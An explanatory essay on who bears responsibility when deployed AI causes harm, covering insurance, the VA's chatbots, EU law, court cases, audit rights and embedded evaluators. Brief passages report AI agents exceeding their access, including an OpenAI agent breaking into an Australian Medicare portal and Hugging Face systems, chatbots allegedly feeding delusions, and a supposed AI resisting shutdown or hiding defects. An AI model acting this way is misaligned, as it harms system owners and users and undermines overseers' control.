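A developer that catches a customer breaking its usage policy faces a similar calculation, except that the main cost of enforcing the policy is losing the customer's fees. Suppose an integrator brings the developer $500,000 in profit a year, and one of the integrator's hospitals is using the assistant to turn away uninsured patients. The developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the story becomes public and costs it $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000. If the developer considers only money, it will keep the account, but it would close the account if the profit were only $50,000 a year.

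We should therefore expect developers to be stricter with small customers than with large ones, and to prefer measures that keep most of the revenue. Microsoft's decision to disable some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions but keep the rest of the contract fits this pattern, although Microsoft's incomplete evidence may also explain the decision, and one case proves little. We should also expect developers not to look very hard for breaches they would then have to punish.

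Developers have a stronger incentive to police misuse that hurts them directly. If a customer is extracting a model's abilities to train a rival, the developer bears most of the loss and has reason to act even if no patient or regulator complains. It also has reason to act on misuse that might lead a government to withdraw the model, as happened with Fable 5. Turning away uninsured patients poses neither risk to the developer.

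Competition tends to weaken enforcement. If the integrator can move to a rival developer within a week, the first developer loses $500,000 a year by closing the integrator's account, and the hospital carries on with another model. Each developer can then justify inaction by arguing that enforcement would achieve nothing. But competition can also favour safety where customers bear the harm and can see the difference between products. A hospital group that has paid for a bad update may well choose the supplier that gives notice of changes.

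Switching costs also give a developer more leverage over its customers and leave them with less over the developer, so they are good for safety only when the developer is the more careful of the two. Suppose moving to another developer would cost the integrator $300,000, and it earns $100,000 from the offending hospital. If the developer threatens to close the account, the integrator will drop the hospital and stay, so the developer can enforce its policy without losing revenue. But the same $300,000 protects a careless developer, because the integrator will tolerate a good deal of unsafe behaviour before it pays that much to leave.

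Money does not explain everything developers do. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then faced losses far larger than the contract was worth.

### Insurance

An insurer could provide part of the incentive the hospital lacks. The tests would save the insurer $240,000 a year in expected claims. If it passed that saving on as a lower premium for hospitals that test, the tests would be worth $400,000 to the hospital, twice what they cost.

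But the insurer has to be able to check that the hospital is doing the testing. Shavell found that insurance leads to proper care when insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly, and tends to reduce care when they cannot. In his model, an insured firm takes no care at all if the law requires full coverage and the insurer cannot observe care. Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a firm has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear.

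Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default, usually at no extra charge. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers dislike it because one fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. A fault in a triage model that serves dozens of hospitals would produce even more claims. Insurers also have little loss history on which to base a price.

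Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" such systems from a general liability policy. A second excludes only "personal and advertising injury", and a third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies to any use of AI, to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content from someone else, and even to the policyholder's internal policies on AI.

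Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that state-level filing records for the exclusions rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by the end of July 2026, with 2,369 already in force. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a form in that state and does not show how many policies contain it. The count also comes from Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Insurance Journal in July that actual use would become clear only as policies came up for renewal. She expected rapid adoption, but thought that some insurers might hold back to avoid losing customers, or might cover AI for an extra premium.

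There is less evidence on insurance prices. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers that decline to cover AI risks at renewal, raise premiums or ask more questions, but it does not say how much premiums typically rise.

An insurance exclusion can make a wealthy operator more careful. If the hospital's insurer stopped paying for the assistant's errors, s would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the tests would be worth $400,000 to the hospital. But the hospital would have to know about the exclusion, and Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients had not checked. A small integrator would hardly change its behaviour, because it could not pay for the harm anyway, and its victims would lose the insurer, the only party able to compensate them.

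Businesses that want the cover back may struggle to buy it. When insurers excluded hacking losses from general policies, they could point customers to separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product for contractors from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. Demand may also be weak. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026), Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance firm CRC Specialty, suggested that businesses recognise the risk but may not pay to insure it until they see real losses.

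So far, most operators have faced few lawsuits. AI lawsuits in the US rose by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal, but almost a quarter of them concerned patents or copyright. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) notes that companies that merely use AI barely appeared in a separate study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Either these companies cause little harm or, in the terms of the model, d is low, and lawsuit counts cannot show which.

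Some specialist policies show how an insurer might try to observe how much care its customers take. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, sells insurance for AI agents to companies that meet its own standard, AIUC-1. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make customers take certain steps to get certified. The standard has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change with each model update. The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy under the standard, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other adversarial tests (announced in InsurTech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

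AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to put forward. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders answer that a rating agency did not have to pay when it was wrong, whereas AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes losses.

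That is a good answer, but it depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps, since an insurer that passes most of its losses to other insurers has less reason to be strict. AIUC also has no financial reason to worry about harm that never leads to a claim on the policy, such as the $400,000 for which nobody holds the hospital responsible.

Ordinary insurers know much less about how their customers use AI. In a 2026 survey for the insurer Travelers, US businesses that buy commercial insurance reported 89 per cent day-to-day AI use across their workforce, while 59 per cent had formal practices to govern it (Hinton, 2026, in *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber*). A formal practice may be only a page on the intranet, so knowing that a business has one gives an insurer little basis for setting a premium.

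### The VA's chatbots

Rules can require a precaution when neither liability nor insurance makes it worthwhile for the operator. But many such rules apply only to high-risk systems and leave the operator to decide which of its systems qualify. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, had to decide this under a 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo tells agencies to identify their "high-impact" uses of AI, which include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. For these uses, agencies must test the AI before launch, complete an impact assessment, continue monitoring, train staff and maintain human oversight.

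VA labelled Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note, high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA did not give that label to VA GPT or Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general chatbots that staff could use with patient information. Staff were using the chatbots for much the same work. Of 135 prompts they had shared through an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Because only the scribe was labelled high-impact, safeguards were required when staff used it to write notes but not when they used the chatbots.

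VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine and stressed the user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may go into a patient's record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5 per cent of the output was invented, and 44 per cent of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study did not test VA's tools.

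Nobody knows how often the chatbots caused errors at VA. The inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify the notes that AI had helped to write. If a chatbot left an allergy out of a summary and a patient received the wrong drug, the report would probably have described a medication error.

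Without the label, VA therefore avoided the cost of the safeguards and went without the monitoring that might have revealed harm. An operator that classifies its own systems can thus lower both c and d. There is no sign that VA's leaders intended this. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and the same White House memo told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Withholding the chatbots would also have had a drawback, since some staff might have turned to unapproved ones.

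VA was also generally willing to use the high-impact label. Its inventory listed 215 uses of AI as high-impact and 152 as not, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The chatbots may have avoided the label because VA classified them by their intended purpose, and a general tool has no specific purpose. A rule based on what staff actually do with a tool would have labeled them high-impact.

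The pattern looks more consistent in government purchasing. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm reviewed civilian agencies' published inventories and found more than 50 uses of AI connected with procurement or administration. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. Timm is a lawyer who represents contractors, and some of these uses may be trivial. Still, a tool that helps an agency reject a company's bid could easily meet the definition of high-impact, and that label would oblige the agency to tell bidders about the tool.

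In 2025, VA's patient safety centre asked for an AI category in the reporting system that VA shares with the Defense Department. It had received no formal decision when the inspectors published a preliminary warning in January 2026. VA's AI leaders then gave the centre a seat on an AI assessment committee, and the centre made plans to add the category. The final report in June recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chatbots it permits, and consider applying the scribe's safeguards to them. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the second in full, though the second only commits it to considering the safeguards.

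## Who answers when a deployed AI system does harm?

VA's AI leaders stressed that the clinician who uses a chatbot is responsible for what goes into the record. That may be fair when the clinician can check the text and reject it. But being responsible can mean having to explain what happened or pay for the damage, or losing a job, licence or contract, and after a single failure each of these can fall on a different person or organisation.

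Suppose a 61-year-old woman comes to the triage hospital with chest pain a week after the bad update. The assistant rates her as non-urgent, the nurse accepts the rating, and she waits five hours while having a heart attack. Her family asks why. The nurse can describe the symptoms and what was on the screen, and the medical director can explain why the hospital bought the assistant. Neither knows why the update changed the ratings of older women. The integrator might find out with the developer's help, but it has no contract with the family.

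If the family sues for negligence, the hospital and its insurer will probably pay, and the liability cap will stop them from recovering much from the integrator. Punishment may fall on the nurse, who had almost no influence over the ratings but is the easiest person to punish. A nursing board can suspend the nurse's licence, whereas the engineer who released the update probably doesn't have one.

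Nobody can punish an AI system for doing harm; engineers can only repair it, by retraining it or shutting it down. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that people behave differently when they know they may later lose their position over a decision, and that an AI system has no position to lose. With autopilots, we hold only the companies that make and use them accountable, and the same could apply to AI systems. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that a company's liability affects what the system does only if the company has already turned that liability into approval steps, access limits and logs. Giving AI systems a stake in their own future could make matters worse, since a system that acted to keep its authority might resist shutdown or hide defects.

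The argument applies best to agents that act without human approval. The triage assistant only proposes a rating, which a nurse has to accept. Her career gives her a reason to check it, but she may check less carefully after seeing many good ratings.

### Provider and operator in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides most duties for high-risk systems between the operator and the "provider". The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In the hospital example, the integrator is the provider of the triage system. The company that trained the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate rules.

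The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the legal text, the integrator would have to register the assistant, correct faults and, when an authority asks, show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital would have to follow the instructions for use, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the hospital had reason to think the assistant was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend its use and tell the integrator and the authorities.

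Those duties would help the nurse who suspects the ratings but has no authority to turn them off, though they would help less with finding the error. The hospital has to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the integrator writes. If the instructions never mention comparing ratings with later diagnoses by age and sex, the hospital could follow them and still miss the error.

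An operator can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, in the wording in force since July 2026, this happens when the operator puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital could do the last of these if its managers told nurses to sort patients with a general chatbot. It would then take on a provider's duties for a system it did not build.

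The hospital can't avoid this through a contract in which the chatbot company agrees to be the provider. The hospital's status depends on what it did with the system, and a private agreement doesn't bind the regulator. The article leaves room for contracts to allocate the obligations differently in cases of rebranding, but it has no such wording for modifications or changes of purpose. A supplier can still promise to do the paperwork or cover the cost, but the regulator can pursue the hospital if the supplier fails to do so.

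A supplier's terms can, however, leave the hospital worse off. The original provider normally has to give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do that with one sentence in its terms, and has good reason to. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. That may be appropriate, because a hospital that cannot document a triage system should not be running one. But the rule deters only hospitals that know about it, and VA's staff were writing clinical notes with general chatbots that VA had never labelled high-impact.

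The Act gives the integrator more help by requiring it and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the integrator needs to comply. This gives a small company a legal argument for terms it could not have won by bargaining. The Commission's AI Office may draft and recommend template terms for these agreements, but it cannot require companies to use them.

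None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include triage, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A triage assistant could fall into both groups. National Law Review notes that Annex III systems were originally due to comply in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

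CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank paper from June 2026, reports that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on how responsibility is divided and what counts as a substantial modification. A hospital that adjusts a model's threshold probably remains an operator, but one that retrains the model on its own patients' data may not.

### Product liability without fault

The AI Act lets authorities penalise providers and operators, but it does not give the injured woman a claim for compensation. She could seek it under the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the cloud, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

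She could therefore claim from the integrator without showing that anyone there did anything wrong. She would still have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Ordinarily a patient would struggle to do this from outside. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in a form that people can understand. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. (In the terms of the previous section, this raises d.)

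The integrator's usual defence, that the nurse made the final decision, would be weaker here because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The liability cap in the hospital's contract does not bind the patient, though it can still determine how the companies share the cost afterwards.

Manufacturers are not the only possible defendants. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* lists importers, fulfilment companies and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. The developer might also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. What the hospital does with the assistant therefore matters under both laws:

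| What the hospital does | Its status under the AI Act | Likely defendant in a no-fault claim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the assistant as sold | Operator | Integrator, perhaps also the developer |
| Puts its own name on the assistant | Provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently | Hospital, probably with the integrator |
| Retrains the assistant on its own records | Provider, if the change is substantial | Hospital, if the change is substantial and outside the integrator's control |
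| Has nurses triage with a general chatbot | Provider | Unclear, possibly the hospital |

The EU's new product liability directive covers injury, including psychological harm, which LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists among the changes that favour claimants. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but the directive would not make it refund a bad trade.

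Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026", so products first sold on December 9 are covered. The original text had "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's summary repeats this, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date. An assistant sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, at least until an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

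A directive also has to be written into national law, and until then a patient generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing this, according to Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, while Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known public progress.

Whether a product met mandatory safety requirements can affect whether a court finds it defective, but the AI Act's requirements for triage systems won't be mandatory for at least another year. Patients injured before then will have to rely on other standards, such as those for medical devices.

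The directive also leaves claims against a careless operator to national law. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Air Canada and Workday

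The best-known ruling on an operator's chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a small financial loss. After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

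Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

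This was an easy case because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website and knew the correct rule. It also failed to give the tribunal the contract terms it relied on, or any information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal hears small claims, so its decisions don't bind other courts. The ruling is decent evidence that an operator cannot blame its software, but it does not help decide when a supplier should also be held responsible, because Moffatt did not sue whoever built the chatbot.

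*Mobley v. Workday* does address suppliers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. But she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of screening out applicants. She worried that distinguishing software from human decision-makers could "gut" anti-discrimination law. By her reasoning, a company would not be an agent if its spreadsheet only applied a filter the employer had written.

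In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide, and in July she extended it to applicants screened by Workday's HiredScore product. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be enormous. A supplier that loses such a case faces far more claims than any single employer would. These rulings decide who may join the case, not whether the software discriminates, and Workday can ask Lin to break up the group once there is more evidence.

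The hospital's integrator would probably argue that a nurse decides each case, so the hospital has delegated nothing. That argument is stronger if nurses often overrule the assistant. If they accept 99 per cent of its ratings, a court may well conclude that the assistant is doing the triage. Logs of how often nurses disagree with the assistant would therefore matter to the integrator's defence as well as to patient safety.

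### The states' case against OpenAI

OpenAI both developed the model behind ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so there is no integrator or hospital to share the blame. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, helped people towards suicide or violence or did not try to dissuade them.

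These are allegations. OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to develop industry-wide policies with the states.

Misleading marketing may be easier to prove than responsibility for a particular death. A family has to show that the chatbot's answers contributed to what a relative did, and the company can argue that other things in that person's life were to blame. A state that sues over misleading claims can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew. But such a case is mainly a way to punish the company and change its conduct. Families may still need their own lawsuits to get compensation, and OpenAI faces more than a dozen of these.

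### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government found out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI probably had no clear legal duty to tell Australia sooner. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. It has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The duty to notify would normally fall on the agency responsible for the portal, which could not report an intrusion it didn't know about. OpenAI was the intruder, and unless its agent had copied personal records, so that OpenAI then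 held them, the scheme probably required nothing of it, presumably because its drafters had criminal intruders in mind.

Other notification rules fit no better. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the reports go to the state, and the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. In the EU, an operator's duty to report covers high-risk systems that the operator is using. An incident clause in a contract protects customers, but the owner of a portal that an agent ends up in may not be a customer.

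A simple rule would fill the gap. A company that learns its AI system has entered someone else's computers without permission would have to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours. But the rule would help only once the company knew about the intrusion. If OpenAI discovered it in a later review of its agents' activity, most of the delay was a failure of monitoring. If somebody there knew in June, somebody either decided not to tell Australia or never considered it.

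Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. This gave some explanation, months late, but publishing a case does not establish who was responsible for telling the victim.

### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an identifiable person own every consequential decision about an AI system. Before acting, an organisation would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. It would add the outcome afterwards. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, while the challengers' names would stay with an independent supervisor so that junior staff could object without risking their careers.

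For the Medicare breach, the record would show who decided whether to notify Australia, and when. The absence of an entry would also be informative. Somebody would at least have had to classify the incident as minor, and the paper proposes that the record include such earlier decisions.

One objection to naming a responsible person is that the person becomes a scapegoat. A hospital under pressure could dismiss whoever is named on the form and leave its purchasing, staffing and testing unchanged. It might even choose the person for that purpose. For instance, if the nurse has to sign every rating, the hospital has someone to hold responsible for each patient, but the nurse could neither test the model nor refuse the update.

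The paper replies that a name is recorded so that decisions don't get lost in committees, and that nobody should take the blame alone when the whole institution has failed. The owner has to be senior, and a review after serious harm would also examine the institution's conditions. It would judge the owner by whether they disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, not by the outcome. A medical director could defend approving an update after proper tests, even if a patient died, but could not defend ignoring the nurse's warning without giving a reason.

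This is a good answer to unfair blame, but it doesn't remove the incentive to play safe. The paper acknowledges that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Similarly, a medical director might switch off a useful assistant because families can trace a death to a bad rating more easily than to a long queue. The paper also accepts that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person.

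Signatures have a mixed record in other professions. The paper cites surgeons, pilots and auditors as professionals who have earned trust by signing for their decisions, but its examples of failure include Arthur Andersen, the auditor that signed Enron's accounts. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

The proposal seems most useful where the named person has the authority to refuse. The hospital would name the medical director as the person who approves each new version, and a doctor on every shift as the person who decides whether to suspend the assistant when a nurse complains. The proposal would still not have covered the chest-pain update if the integrator had installed it without notice, because there would have been no decision for anyone at the hospital to sign.

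## What can a right to audit reveal?

A medical director who has to approve an update needs evidence about it, and other companies hold most of that evidence. An audit right lets someone inspect a company's records and systems or question its staff to check whether it is meeting its duties. Few AI contracts contain one, and a hospital could learn a great deal or almost nothing from it, depending on its terms.

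### Two versions of one clause

The integrator might offer the triage hospital this:

> Once a year, on 60 days' notice and at its own expense, the Customer may request information reasonably needed to confirm that the Supplier is complying with this Agreement. The Supplier may respond by providing a current certificate from an assessor of its choice. The Customer will keep all such information confidential.

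A hospital with more bargaining power might get this:

> The Customer, or an independent auditor it chooses, may at any time test the version of the Product in use and any version due to replace it, with cases the Supplier has not seen. Within five working days of a request, the Supplier will hand over the text, rating and model version of every case from the Customer's sites in the past 24 months, its own test results by age and sex, and its record of who approved each version. Within the same period, it will let the auditor interview those people. The Supplier will obtain the same rights against any company whose model it uses. The Customer may share the findings with regulators, affected patients and other customers. If the Product under-rates more than 2 per cent of urgent cases in any group of patients, the Supplier will pay for the audit and restore the previous version within 24 hours.

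Suppose the bad update arrives in March and a nurse becomes suspicious in April. Under the weak clause, the hospital asks for information and in June receives a certificate showing that the integrator encrypts its data, which is enough to comply in full. Under the strong clause, the hospital could test the assistant the same day and have the logs within a week.

Sixty days' notice is reasonable for interviews, but it defeats a test, because a supplier can change software in the meantime. The cost rule also matters. If an audit costs $50,000, a hospital that has only a nurse's suspicion may not risk the money. When the supplier pays for a bad result, an audit is cheap for a hospital that turns out to be right and expensive for one that is merely curious. (Whether auditors stay honest when the company they audit pays them is a matter for the next section.)

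Under the weak clause, a hospital that found the error could not warn the integrator's other hospitals, so each would have to discover it separately. The weak clause also specifies no consequence for a bad finding, so the hospital would have to argue about whether there is a breach. The strong clause settles that in advance, though it requires more legal work. In a sample of 40 women, one mistake is 2.5 per cent, which would be enough to trigger the remedy unless the contract also sets a minimum sample size.

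The integrator can fairly object that dozens of hospitals could use the strong clause in the same month. One audit of each new version, with a report that every hospital can read, would probably cost everyone less.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor who can only send the assistant cases and read its ratings can find the chest-pain error, but has to know roughly which patients to test. Suppose older women with chest pain make up 2 per cent of arrivals, and the update under-rates a quarter of them. If the auditor tries 100 past cases at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them shows the error. With 20 cases of older women with chest pain, the chance of missing it falls to 0.3 per cent. The auditor can also send the same symptoms twice and change only the age and sex. A different rating shows that these details affect the assistant's output, but not why.

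The auditor should query the product that the nurses use, not the developer's model on its own. OpenAI notes in its advice on outside evaluations that a model's performance also depends on its environment and setup. The model might rate chest pain correctly by itself but badly under the integrator's standing instructions.

Logs record what happened to actual patients. By matching ratings with later diagnoses, an auditor could work out when the error began and which women waited too long. But the auditor has to trust whoever kept the logs, and they omit any patient the front desk turned away before anyone typed in her symptoms.

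Somebody probably has to inspect the model to find the cause. An auditor with both versions could run the same cases through each to confirm that the update changed the ratings, then look through the new training data for a reason. Evaluators of the most capable models also ask for the raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

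Records and interviews can establish what a company knew. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the same report. As Markus Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, which nobody could have discovered by querying Claude.

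### Why the hospital's right stops at the integrator

The hospital's audit right binds the integrator, which did not train the model. To address this, the strong clause requires the integrator to obtain the same rights against the developer, but a small integrator probably can't. If it signs anyway and the developer refuses, the hospital has a claim for breach of contract, up to the liability cap, but still can't access the model.

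Large developers secure this kind of right for themselves. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* let the company run ad hoc security checks on its suppliers' staff and obtain information to support those checks. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* explicitly mention subcontractors and let OpenAI require extra checks before their staff access its systems. Both documents deal with security rather than how a model behaves, but they show that inspection rights can reach down a supply chain when the company at the top has enough bargaining power. A hospital is at the other end of the chain, so its best hope of learning about the developer is an audit carried out by someone else.

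### Four levels of assurance

The hospital then has to decide how much to trust that audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers.

At AAL-1, auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust, and their findings mainly cover a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible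 yet, so every audit still depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and two work for the insurer AIUC. They would gain if audits became standard, but the scale does not flatter them, since it classes the best existing work as level one of four.

The levels describe what the auditor knows. A hospital that reads only a redacted report knows less, and it has to trust both the auditor and whatever the auditor accepted without checking.

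Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust models and the software around them, and users start using them differently. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. A finding on the triage assistant might hold for one model version, one set of standing instructions and one threshold for urgency. If the integrator changed any of these, the medical director could no longer rely on the finding, even if the report was only a week old.

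The paper recommends occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, because repeating everything after each change would be too slow and expensive. It also recommends extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. The hospital could similarly review the integrator once a year, rerun its chest-pain cases on each new version and check the ratings for older women every week.

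Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, addresses part of this problem by proposing that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. Similarly, an auditor of a hospital's assistant could test the claim that it under-rates at most 2 per cent of urgent cases in any group, but not the claim that it is safe.

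### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked from documents or tested a nearly finished model. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In another exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

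Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late. Some of the worst failures may happen while the developer is still using the model internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did it long before any final test would have taken place.

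In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

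OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors.

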